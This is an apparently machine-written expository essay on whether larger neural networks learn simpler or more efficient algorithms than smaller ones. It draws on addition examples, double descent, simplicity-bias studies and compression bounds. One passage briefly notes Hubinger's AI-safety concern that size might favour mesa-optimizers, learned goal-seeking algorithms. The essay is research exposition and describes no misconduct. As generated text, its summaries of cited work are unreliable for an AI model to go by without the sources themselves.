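# Whether larger neural networks learn more elegant algorithms than smaller ones on the same task

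## What the hypothesis says, and what makes a learned algorithm elegant

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs match a set of examples. When researchers train a small network and a large one on the same task, the large one usually does better. One possible explanation is that greater size makes training more likely to produce a better algorithm, meaning one that is shorter to state, needs less computation on big problems, or is right on more inputs. "Elegant" is shorthand for those three properties. Alternatively, the large network may run the same algorithm with fewer errors, store more answers, or learn tasks that the small one never learns.

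### Size, error and inductive bias

A typical network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a parameter, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. The size, or scale, of a network is its number of parameters, which grows with both width and depth. Doubling the width of a plain network roughly quadruples the parameters, since every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, while doubling the depth roughly doubles them. Extra width lets a network do more computations in parallel, while extra depth lets it do more steps in sequence.

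Training error is how badly the network does on the examples it trained on, and test error is how badly it does on examples the researchers held back. An overparameterized network, one with more parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly, can bring its training error to zero in a huge number of ways. Those solutions give the same answers on the training data but can differ on other inputs. Inductive bias is whatever makes training more likely to reach some of these solutions than others. It can come from the network's design, the rule that updates the parameters, or a penalty on large parameters. The solution also depends on chance, because every run starts from random parameters, and two runs that differ only in this random starting point, the seed, can end in different solutions.

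### One function, several algorithms

A function pairs each input with an output. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from the input to the output, and many algorithms can compute the same function.

One way to add two whole numbers below 1,000 is to write down every answer in advance. There are 1,000 choices for each number, so the table has 1,000,000 entries. No sum exceeds 1,998, so each entry takes 11 bits and the whole table takes 11 million. The table gives any answer in one step, but it has no entry for 1,000 + 1. A table that covers four-digit numbers needs 100 million entries, and each further digit multiplies the count by 100.

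The schoolbook method of addition works column by column from the right. Each column has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and each case gives a digit to write and a carry to pass on. A table of all 200 cases takes about 1,000 bits, and the method also needs a short instruction to move left and repeat. It takes one step per column and is correct for numbers of any length.

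The two procedures compute the same function for numbers below 1,000, so a researcher could check all one million sums and still not know which one was running. To tell them apart, the researcher has to look at how long the procedure is, how the amount of computation it needs grows, or what it does with four-digit numbers. Calling an algorithm "elegant" conflates these three properties.

The first is description length, the number of bits needed to specify a solution. Its ideal form is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The million-entry table has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program (the schoolbook method inside a loop) can print it. If we measure the function they compute, both algorithms therefore have the same Kolmogorov complexity. Only a measure applied to the mechanism, as the network encodes it, distinguishes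 them. Parameter count is not a substitute, since many of a network's parameters can be zero, redundant or copies of each other.

The second property is how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. Computer scientists describe this growth without constant factors, and a lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare calls this a scaling law that long predates the ones in deep learning. Schoolbook addition takes a number of steps proportional to the number of digits. Counting on one's fingers, which means starting from the first number and adding one as many times as the second number requires, takes up to 999 steps for three-digit numbers and nearly ten billion for ten-digit ones.

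The third is correctness on inputs outside the training data. For addition, the natural test is length generalization, which means solving problems longer than any seen in training.

These properties can conflict. Counting has an even shorter description than the schoolbook method and is correct on every input, but it is impractically slow. The table is the fastest method, but it has the longest description and covers the fewest inputs. Chip designers face the same tradeoff with the carry-lookahead adder, a circuit that works out in advance which blocks of columns will pass a carry along. It can work out the carries for 64 columns in about six rounds instead of 64, but it needs extra circuitry, so it is a longer algorithm that runs faster. If large networks learn faster algorithms, those algorithms may therefore also be longer, and calling them "more elegant" means little without specifying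 in which respect.

This conflict matters in practice for neural networks. An ordinary network has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it cannot work through a very long number one digit at a time. A language model also normally writes the leftmost digit of a sum first, so it has to work out the carries before it starts. A shallow network may have to use a bulky parallel method where a deep one could use the short sequential one. In that case the extra layers make the better algorithm possible, but they do not necessarily make training prefer it.

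### The hypothesis and its rivals

Suppose many networks of two sizes are trained from different seeds on the same task, with the same data and training method, until both sizes fit the training data equally well. The hypothesis is that the larger networks will more often learn an algorithm that is more elegant in some named respect. This makes three hypotheses, one per property, and evidence for one need not support the others. Each is a comparative claim, which can hold even if the algorithms that large networks learn are not elegant in any absolute sense.

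A large network can behave like a small one if training leaves the extra units unused. In *Inductive biases stick around*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger defends the stronger view that larger models can be simpler despite having more parameters.

For addition at least, even a small network has enough parameters to hold a correct algorithm. In 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos set up a public contest to build the smallest transformer (the network design behind today's language models) that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 held-out sums. A full table for that task would have 10²⁰ entries. The best network with parameters set by hand has 10 of them, and the best trained network has 62; both score 100%. These counts are somewhat low because the rules count shared parameters once and leave out fixed codes for digit positions, so part of the algorithm's description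 is in the design. Still, several contestants saw accuracy jump sharply at around 800 parameters before better tricks brought the trained record down. For a while, there was a wide range of sizes at which a network could hold a correct addition algorithm but training mostly failed to find it. Any effect of size would have to come from this difference between what a network can hold and what training finds. But the hypothesis is about which solutions training favors, and failing to find any good solution doesn't yet show that it favors a worse one.

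Three rival explanations account for better test scores without any better algorithm.

On the precision account, both networks run the same procedure, but the larger one makes fewer errors. If each step goes wrong independently with probability *p*, a calculation of *n* steps comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 1% error rate per step gives 82% accuracy at 20 steps and 37% at 100, while a 0.1% error rate gives 98% and 90%. Someone who saw only the scores at 100 steps might well conclude that the more accurate network had learned something the other had not.

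On the storage account, a larger network stores more special cases, though it may also use a general method. For example, a network could memorize the sums of three-digit blocks and join the blocks by some general rule. A larger network would then memorize the sums of longer blocks.

The final explanation, coverage, is that the larger network learns more tasks. A language model's training text contains thousands of tasks, some of them rare, so its average performance can improve while its algorithm for each familiar task stays the same. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) develops this explanation. It distinguishes a small model that would match the larger model's loss (its average prediction error) if trained on more data from one that would never match it, even with unlimited data. The second kind of small model cannot learn some part of the training distribution.

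The four explanations make different predictions about how a network handles unfamiliar inputs, how its performance depends on runtime, and what a researcher should find inside it. Runtime is the computation spent on one problem at test time, whether in layers, loops, search steps or written reasoning. In the table below, a circuit is the smallest part of a network that reproduces the network's behaviour on a task when a researcher disrupts the rest.

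| Explanation | Unfamiliar inputs | Runtime | Internal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithm | The larger network stays right on kinds of input where the smaller one breaks down, if the gain is in correctness | The work required grows more slowly with problem size, if the gain is in cost | The two networks carry out different procedures |
| Precision | Both fail on the same kinds of input, the larger one less often | Work grows at the same rate in both; repeating or checking steps narrows the gap | The same procedure, with less noise or more backup copies |
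| Storage | The advantage fades with distance from the training data | Extra runtime adds little, since a lookup has nothing left to compute | Many narrow parts, each active on few inputs |
| Coverage | No advantage on tasks that both have learned | No difference on shared tasks; on the others, more runtime does not rescue the smaller network | Matching circuits for shared tasks, and additional circuits in the larger network |

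A raw score on unfamiliar inputs is the weakest of these tests, because a network can score higher by running the same algorithm more precisely, without generalizing any better. How accuracy declines as steps are added is more informative. If errors are independent, the logarithm of accuracy falls linearly with the number of steps, and a larger network running the same algorithm has a gentler slope. A different algorithm should produce a differently shaped curve or different kinds of errors. Real networks may also mix all four, for instance by running a general method and also storing the most common cases.

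### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early statement of the hypothesis is Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI had announced that May. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, and could do some arithmetic and learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had trained it specifically for either. Branwen starts from the idea that a big network contains a vast number of sub-models. Many overfit, but in different ways, so they average out and leave a preference for simple solutions. However, Branwen also writes that "neural nets are lazy": a network is quickest to learn sub-models that memorize or rely on surface features, and it ends up with those if training stops early or has too little data.

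Arithmetic is Branwen's main example of how memorization stops being the simplest solution. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that the general algorithm for addition would take up, so memorization is simpler on a modest data set. But a sub-model that memorized all the arithmetic in text from the whole internet would have to grow enormous, so the general algorithm eventually becomes the simplest way to predict the data.

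This argument depends heavily on data. The algorithm is favored once the stored answers take more bits than it does, which depends on how many sums the training text contains. In theory this happens early, because the 200 schoolbook cases take about as many bits as 90 entries of the big table. The network must also be big enough to contain the arithmetic sub-model, and it must contain enough sub-models for the averaging to work. Only the second of these size requirements is the hypothesis about inductive bias, and Branwen suggested it based on several strands of research, without measurements to support it. He leaves open why GPT-2, unlike GPT-3, failed to learn new tasks from its prompt. GPT-2 may have been too small or too shallow, or it may not have been trained for long enough.

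A year later, Branwen went further in a paragraph labelled as speculation in the newsletter issue *May 2021 News* (2021). Branwen described intelligence as the execution of "small simplicity-weighted programs" and proposed that the best way to find them is to search the smooth landscape of a highly overparameterized network, where memorization gives way to "algorithmic generalization". In this view, a larger network makes the search easier, but the programs it finds are small.

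Branwen has since attached demanding conditions to the idea. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a later essay also labeled speculative, Branwen argues that current language models settle into an efficient mix of memorized data and statistical shortcuts, miss the true underlying algorithm, and memorize more as they get bigger. Reaching the true algorithm would take networks perhaps a hundred times larger than usual, small and varied data sets, and high learning rates, meaning large parameter updates that push the network out of the first solution it finds. The extra size should go into depth, because wide networks tend to memorize. If this is right, AI companies could continue ordinary scaling for a long time without producing the effect, and comparing two commercial models of different sizes would be a poor test of it.

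In a forum debate after GPT-3's release, one participant also used addition to forecast how later models would behave under two views of scaling. On the weak view, a bigger model interpolates better between rarer examples, so GPT-4 would nearly always carry the 1 when adding three-digit numbers and would start to do well at five digits, but would often fail to carry across several places. On the strong view, an algorithm that extrapolates eventually becomes the best way to predict text containing sums. GPT-5, say, would "actually learn addition" and could add 15-digit numbers even if its developers had removed every sum of ten or more digits from the training data. The participant thought the weak view was more likely to be right for many kinds of task.

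Nobody has done the scrubbing, but *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial answer. It tested GPT-5 and six other systems from 2024 and 2025 on a hundred random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, asking for just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and most of the models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. So GPT-5 had not learned addition in the sense of the strong forecast, although bigger models generally did better.

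Most of the mistakes, however, fell into two classes that do not look like gaps in a table. In one, the model shifted one number sideways against the other. In the other, it got a borderline carry wrong, carrying when a column came to 9 or failing to carry when it came to 10. Together these covered 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The carrying mistakes behaved largely like independent slips with a fixed chance at each borderline column, which is the (1 − *p*)ⁿ pattern. This fits the precision account rather well, at least for that part of the errors. The shifts seem to come partly from the way models read long numbers in chunks of several digits. They recur at regular intervals of length, and some models did better on certain longer numbers than on shorter ones. The comparison is loose evidence about size, since the models also differ in training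 data and design. An error pattern is also only indirect evidence of the procedure that produced it, and studies of the circuits themselves find several flawed mechanisms that jointly push towards the right answer.

Zach Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), which Furman presents as a synthesis of ideas already common among researchers, is the fullest recent case for the general picture. Its thesis is that deep learning works because it searches tractably for simple programs that explain the data. The model for this is Solomonoff induction, an idealized learner that considers every possible program, gives shorter ones more weight (a program of *k* bits gets weight 2⁻ᵏ) and keeps those that fit its observations. No computer can carry it out exactly. Furman suggests that gradient descent, the usual training method, gets similar results by entirely different means.

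Furman uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which works on only a few inputs. A piece that took every input at once would just be a lookup table. The term covers how a network computes its answers as well as which answers it gives. His clearest example is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113) from about 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorized those pairs and did no better than chance on the others. Much later in training, its accuracy on the others jumped to nearly perfect. By then its parameters placed the numbers around a circle and added them by adding angles. Memorization and the angle method fit the training data equally well, so something other than fit must have favoured the angle method. Furman points to weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

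He argues that more parameters help by enlarging the space of programs under search. The larger space contains more bad programs, but the preference for simplicity filters them out, and a larger search is more likely to find the simple program where a smaller one would have found only memorization. To support the filter, he cites a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained the same image classifier on real labels and on random ones. It fitted both, but did well on new images only after training on real labels. Random labels have no short program to find, so the classifier could only memorize them.

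Furman acknowledges that the examples show networks can learn compositional algorithms, but not that they always do or that training has a consistent bias towards simplicity. Furman also notes that there is not yet an exact definition of a program inside a network. Parameters vary continuously, so a network that runs program A can be changed gradually into one that runs program B, with no clear point at which the program switches. It is also unexplained how gradient descent could favour short programs when its objective does not include program length.

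A larger space of programs contains more ways to memorize as well as more ways to generalize, so a network learns the simple program only if the preference for simplicity stays strong enough as the space grows. Furman thinks it does, citing the success of scaling. But that success is what needs explaining, and precision, storage and coverage would each produce it too.

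## Theoretical arguments that more parameters favour simpler solutions

Furman's argument works only if the preference for simplicity stays strong as the network grows, and classical statistics gives a reason to doubt that it does. A model with too few parameters misses real patterns in the data, while one with too many also fits noise, such as measurement errors, and so predicts new cases badly. Test error should therefore follow a U shape as the model grows, and textbooks recommended the model size at the bottom of the U.

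### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed that the U-shaped curve of test error against model size is only part of a longer curve. They fitted two-layer networks of increasing size to 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They kept the first layer's values random and trained only the last layer's weights, the parameters that multiply its inputs. As the number of units grew, test error fell and then climbed to a peak at 10,000 units, where the model could only just fit its training images and could not classify new ones. Past the peak, the error fell again, to below the lowest point of the U. Belkin and colleagues called this pattern double descent, and the size at which a model can just fit its data the interpolation threshold. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious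 or Different* (2025) dates the pattern's discovery to some three decades before their paper.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same shape in networks with all their layers trained, including image classifiers and translation transformers. Their main experiment trained an 18-layer image classifier at many widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with wrong labels on 15% of the training photographs. This label noise makes the peak much taller. Without it, the peak on CIFAR-10 flattened into a plateau, though a peak remained on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. Within each family, the networks varied in width but not depth, so these results are not evidence about extra layers.

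The position of the peak depends on training time and the amount of data as well as network size. Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it still reaches close to zero training error, and the peak appears where this number is near the size of the data set. Longer training raises this number, so a single large network can pass through the peak as it trains, getting better, then worse, then better again. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that this requires label noise above a critical level. Some translation models did worse with 4.5 times as many sentences, because the extra data moved the peak up to their size. The second descent may not continue as networks get wider. With a lot of label noise and few examples, a network of medium width can do better than a very wide one.

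### Why a larger network can contain a smoother fit

Every model past the threshold fits the training data perfectly, so a better fit cannot explain why the larger ones predict new data better. Belkin and colleagues propose that larger models do better because they can represent more functions, including smoother ones that fit the training data.

A linear model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. If the model has one feature, and its only data point has feature value 0.5 and target 1, only a weight of 2 fits. If the point also has a second feature, with value 1, any weights with 0.5*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 fit, including (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−18, 10). The norm, the usual measure of the size of a set of weights, is the square root of the sum of their squares. The fitting pair with the smallest norm is (0.4, 0.8), at 0.89, less than half the norm of the one-feature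 fit.

For one data point with target 1, the smallest possible norm is 1/√(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + …), where the *x*'s are the feature values. Adding a feature never decreases the sum, so it never increases the smallest norm. A small norm makes the function smooth in the sense that if the features change by some distance, the output changes by at most the norm times that distance.

The same example explains the peak. If the only feature is barely present in the data, with value 0.05, the weight must be 20, and an error of 0.1 in the target shifts it by 2. At the threshold, no other weight fits. If we add a second feature with value 1, the smallest weights that fit are about (0.05, 1), and the same error shifts them by only about 0.1.

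Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data here, even without a penalty on large ones. If the weights start at zero, every update changes them in proportion to the feature values (0.5, 1), so they move along that line until they reach (0.4, 0.8), where the error is zero. Belkin and colleagues give an example with ten data points. The norm of the fit was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve through the points looked much smoother with 4,000.

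This argument does compare model sizes. If one class of functions contains another, the larger class's smoothest fit is at least as smooth as the smaller one's. But the larger class also contains fits like (−18, 10), so training has to pick the smoothest one. There is a proof that it does for linear models. But a deep network cannot even start with all its weights at zero, because it would never learn. Nakkiran and colleagues wrote that training leads to good solutions "for reasons we don't yet understand".

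The smallest fit also depends on how the features are scaled. If we record the second feature in units ten times as large, its value shrinks tenfold and the smallest fitting weights become (1.92, 0.38). For a new input with only the first feature present, at value 1, the prediction jumps from 0.4 to 1.92, although the data have not changed. Scaling also affected a demonstration on Nakkiran and colleagues' blog, where they fitted a polynomial of degree 1,000 to noisy samples from a cubic curve and it followed the cubic closely. A reader pointed out that the scaling of their building blocks favoured low degrees, and that with equal scaling the fit was grossly wrong. They agreed that the choice matters a great deal, but noted that the rescaled curve was still fairly smooth apart from local spikes and did better than one of degree 20. Extra parameters allow a smoother function, but the design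 determines what counts as smooth and whether that suits the task.

A more basic problem is that test error can fall without any change of algorithm. Belkin's random-feature models all compute the features, multiply them by the weights and add the results, yet their test error falls a long way as they grow. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that averaging the outputs of several networks helped a lot near the threshold, which suggests that much of the peak comes from variation between runs. If a wide network reduces that variation by averaging internally, its advantage is in precision rather than in the algorithm it learns.

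### From better predictions to simpler models

In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Hubinger extends the argument by comparing two networks of different sizes that both have zero training error on the same data. Since both fit the data equally well, if the larger one predicts better, its advantage must come from the inductive bias of training. If that bias is roughly a preference for simplicity, the larger network must have found a simpler solution. He concludes that "larger models can actually be simpler than smaller models".

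Hubinger limits the claim in two ways. He accepts that larger models can be more complex below the threshold. He also doesn't think larger models have lower Kolmogorov complexity if we count every digit of every weight, since weights contain a lot of noise. His claim is about an "essential complexity" that remains once the noise is gone, which he gives no way to measure. The question interests him because of AI safety, where he worries about mesa-optimizers, which are learned algorithms that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. He expects mesa-optimizers to be compact, so if size favours compact solutions, it may favour them too.

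One commenter replied that the peak appears only if training continues far longer than necessary. Practitioners usually stop early, when the error on held-out data stops improving, and then performance improves steadily with size. The commenter thought that the greater range of functions and the better inductive bias both help at all sizes, with no switch from one to the other at the threshold. I think this reply weakens the evidence for the claim more than the claim itself. Without the peak, the remaining evidence is that larger networks predict better, which precision, storage and coverage also explain.

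Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, accepted after Nakkiran's experiments that double descent is real, but he doubted the conclusion Hubinger drew from it. He argued that whatever makes training prefer good solutions is always at work, so it should also help at the threshold. Hubinger answered that this bias only selects among solutions that fit the data equally well, and that there are very few of these at the threshold. The linear example supports Hubinger, because with one feature and one data point, only a weight of 2 fits exactly, so a preference among exact fits can't change the result.

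Shah had another doubt that is harder to answer. He expected powerful AI systems to train on so much data that they never reach the threshold, and noted that even the largest version of GPT-2 did not fully fit its training text. Belkin and colleagues had similarly estimated that a network may need around a billion parameters to fit ImageNet exactly, since it contains about a million images in a thousand classes. Many image classifiers had fewer parameters at the time, so Belkin's group thought the classical U-shaped curve was a better guide for ImageNet. Shah later favoured the explanation based on variation between runs, and guessed that Hubinger's arguments would fail if it was correct.

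Hubinger also argues in a footnote that if two hypotheses fit equally well and one generalizes better, then by Occam's razor it must be the simpler one. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that no proven result supports this inference. Classical theory links generalization to the simplicity of the whole class of functions that a learner could return, and a small class can consist entirely of complicated functions. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. Even the compression-based bounds that look like one depend on an assumption about the data. Description length also depends on the language used, so there is no neutral fact about which of two functions has the shorter description. Defining "simple" as "whatever generalizes" would make larger networks simpler by definition, without telling us anything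 about their algorithms.

Another commenter on Hubinger's post asked people to stop saying "simple" because it covers both smoothness and short description. A tall square wave is easy to describe but not smooth. Penalizing large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights shortens the description without making the function smoother. In the linear example, (0, 1) arguably has the shortest description, since it ignores one feature and copies the other, but gradient descent finds (0.4, 0.8) instead. A strong preference for smoothness would also count against carrying in addition, because changing 999 + 0 to 999 + 1 alters one digit of the input and every digit of the answer.

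The bias may involve more than smoothness, however. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compared networks with an ideal compressor that minimizes the bits needed to state a rule plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes. As the amount of training data grew, the networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features in the same order as the compressor did. This is evidence that networks favour short descriptions of the data, but the amount of data drives the change, as in Branwen's argument about arithmetic.

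### Short algorithms and fast ones

In a later forum debate, Hubinger gave a different reason to expect larger networks to be "more simplicity-biased". A small network can run only algorithms that need little computation, which acts like a strong preference for speed. A larger network can also run algorithms that need more computation. The preference for speed then matters less, and the preference for simplicity matters more because it has more algorithms to select from.

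Counting on one's fingers is a short but slow way to add. A network with few layers cannot do it for large numbers, but one with thousands of layers could. If Hubinger is right, larger networks should tend towards algorithms that are shorter but slower, making them more elegant in one sense and less in another. Experiments that vary runtime can test this. The argument also fits depth better than width, since only depth adds sequential steps, but the double-descent experiments he started from varied width.

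A critic in the debate replied that training searches over the weights of an arithmetic circuit, not over programs, and that the circuit's structure, size and runtime are fixed in advance. Every setting of the weights takes the same number of multiplications, so no candidate is faster than another. The critic concluded that theorems about learners that weigh programs by length or speed do not apply. Hubinger said that it was trivial to restrict the theory to algorithms of a fixed size, and the critic asked for an example.

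The critic is right that the theorems do not carry over automatically. But a small network and a large one are both fixed circuits, and the larger one can hold procedures with more steps. The critic's point applies more strongly to what "short" means inside such a circuit. A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* had explained the difficulty. In an ordinary network each weight acts once per input, so a loop that runs ten times needs ten separate copies of its instructions. Training adjusts each copy without coordinating it with the others, so it has to find the same step ten times. Transformers reuse their weights at every position in the text, but in parallel, and steps that depend on each other still need different layers. Recurrent networks are the exception because they feed their output back through the same weights. A procedure that is short as a program can thus be long as a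 set of weights, and a preference for short sets of weights would not favour it.

### How much of parameter space simple functions fill

Another line of work starts from how many parameter settings make a network compute each function. In a hypothetical network with 100 parameters, each either 0 or 1, function A might need 20 parameters to have particular values while the other 80 can be anything, and function B might need 50. Then 2⁻²⁰ of all possible settings compute A and 2⁻⁵⁰ compute B, so a random setting is about a billion times as likely to compute A. If training behaves roughly like picking at random among the settings that fit the data, it will favour functions that leave more parameters free.

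Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured how often random weights produce simple functions, using functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, and so 2¹²⁸ such functions. They drew 100 million random sets of weights for a ten-layer network and estimated the complexity *K* of each resulting function by how well its list of 128 answers compresses. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows as 2ᴷ, so the two nearly cancel. A random network is therefore about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, whereas a function chosen at random from all 2¹²⁸ is almost certain to be complex.

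Mingard and colleagues then trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit those 64 answers, and a learner that favours none of them does no better than chance on the other inputs. The network did well when the target function was simple. It did considerably worse on simple targets when they started it from much larger random weights, which weakens its bias towards simple functions. Even then, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. The bias has to be very strong to outweigh the number of complex functions.

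This argument does not imply that a larger network favours simple solutions more strongly. If the imaginary network doubled to 200 parameters and the extra 100 could take any value, the number of settings that compute A would grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, but so would the total, so A's share would still be 2⁻²⁰ and B's 2⁻⁵⁰. Size would matter only if it changed how many parameters have to be fixed to compute each function. Mingard and colleagues found that the results for their small network closely matched calculations for infinitely wide ones, and they also conclude that size "is not an important factor" in why networks generalize at all. They leave open whether width helps a network that already generalizes to do better, which is the question here.

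In theory, adding layers can either strengthen or weaken the bias towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof that in infinitely wide networks with a common type of unit, the bias towards functions that give nearly the same answer everywhere grows with every added layer. With another type of unit and large starting weights, added layers weaken the bias, and in the limit of infinite depth every function becomes equally likely. All these results concern functions, so they cannot show a bias towards one of two algorithms that compute the same function, such as looking up sums in a table and adding by the schoolbook method.

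Researchers also disagree about whether training behaves like random picking. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tried to reconcile two earlier results. Peleg and Hein had guessed weights at random until a network fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and these networks did worse than ones trained normally. Yang and colleagues, using far more data, had found that typical networks that fit the data did about as well as trained ones or better. Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, and a sampling method from physics that estimates how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. They then compared the test accuracy of a typical network that fits its training images perfectly with that of networks trained by gradient descent. One comparison roughly doubled the number of parameters, from 75,958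 to 151,862, by widening the network.

| Data set and number of training images | Typical fit, base network | Typical fit, wider network | Gradient descent, base network | Gradient descent, wider network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 30.9% | 58.7% | 59.5% |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 68.7% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 77.1% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 30 | 31.7% | 33.4% | 58.8% | 61.2% |
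| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 62.0% | 76.5% | 77.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 68.1% | 76.4% | 79.6% |

With 30 images, gradient descent is 27 to 30 percentage points more accurate than the typical fit, so something about training matters besides the share of parameter space that solutions occupy. The gap generally shrinks with more data. Widening the network raises the typical fit's accuracy in five of the six cases, by at most 2.4 points. This is the most direct evidence that a larger network's space of solutions is itself slightly better, but the effect may depend on the set-up, since Peleg and Hein found that width helped trained networks but not randomly guessed ones. Adding a layer has mixed effects.

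### The case for scarcity

An old argument is that more parameters should instead favour more complex solutions. Suppose the training data are 100,000 of the million sums of three-digit numbers. Storing their answers takes 11 bits each, or 1.1 million bits. A network whose parameters can encode only 10,000 bits cannot store them all, so if it gets them all right it must have found a shorter method. A network that can encode 10 million bits could either use such a method or store the answers, and only its inductive bias would keep it from storing them.

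Unlike the arguments for size, this one is supported by a theorem. If a learner can return at most |*H*| different functions and returns one that fits *m* random examples perfectly, then with probability 1 − δ its error on new examples of the same kind is at most (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))/*m*. For the small network |*H*| is 2¹⁰˒⁰⁰⁰, so we can be 99% confident that its error is below 7%. For the large network the bound is 6,900%, which guarantees nothing. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that this type of guarantee holds even if the world is not simple. But it applies only when the new examples resemble the old ones, so it does not cover four-digit sums.

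A large network that could memorize its training data will not necessarily do so. Mingard and colleagues tested this by discarding every solution above a chosen limit of complexity. Error was lowest when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. As they raised the limit further, error grew steadily for a learner with no bias but hardly changed for a network strongly biased toward simple solutions, so spare capacity neither helped that network nor harmed it much.

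Scarcity can also lead a network to economise in ways that don't produce an elegant algorithm. A small network may fit its data with a superficial cue that happens to work in the training set. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* uses a low-capacity network to detect such shortcuts, on the grounds that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution. Small networks can also save space by using each neuron for several purposes. Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) describes simple networks that do this to represent more features than they have neurons. The result is compact, but it is not the clean procedure one would expect from the argument from scarcity.

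Label noise explains much of the apparent conflict between this argument and double descent, in which the smallest network that fits the data does worst. With wrong labels on 15% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, a network has to store about 7,500 exceptions, which takes around 54,000 bits that no algorithm can shorten. A network only just big enough to do so has no capacity left for the pattern in the other labels. Correct sums contain no exceptions, so the smallest network that gets them all right may well have the most compact algorithm, as the 62-parameter adder suggests. That algorithm may still be hard to find by training. Mingard and colleagues note that researchers can often remove more than 90% of a trained network's parameters with no loss of performance, although the full network may be easier to train than the reduced one. Extra parameters could therefore help training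 reach a short solution that does not need them.

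## Measurements of how simple large networks are

If extra parameters help training reach shorter solutions, a large trained network should compress into a smaller file than a small network trained on the same data. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, claims in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that trained networks with more parameters do compress to a smaller total size than networks with fewer. For this to be true, a network with ten times the parameters would need a compression ratio more than ten times as high.

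### File sizes and flat directions

Two common ways to compress a network are quantization, which rounds each weight to a few bits, and pruning, which sets weights to zero. The compressed file and the program that unpacks it together describe the network, so their combined length is an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity, though a better compressor might find a shorter description. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that even the simplest measure, parameters times bits per parameter, is a valid description language, so which of two networks ranks as simpler can depend on the language we choose.

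Wilson cares about file size because it gives a guarantee. Suppose a code fixed before training describes the network in *K* bits, and the network trained on *n* examples. Then with probability 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

If a network fits 50,000 training examples perfectly, its test error is below 8.3% when *K* is 1,000 and below 26% when *K* is 10,000, with 95% confidence. The formula for this bound does not include the number of parameters. Wilson cites a bound of this type that limits the error of a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of parameters to 16.6%.

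The evidence that *K* falls as networks grow comes from earlier studies. Maddox and colleagues (2020) measured effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which changing the weights makes the loss rise steeply. Each direction counts for λ/(λ + α), where λ is the curvature of the loss in that direction and α is a cutoff. With α = 1, curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 count for 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, so three parameters amount to about 1.5 effective ones. Wilson repeated the measurement on an 18-layer image classifier at increasing widths and found that effective dimensionality rose until the network could fit its training data, then fell. A compressor can round weights coarsely in flat directions, so fewer steep directions should mean a smaller file.

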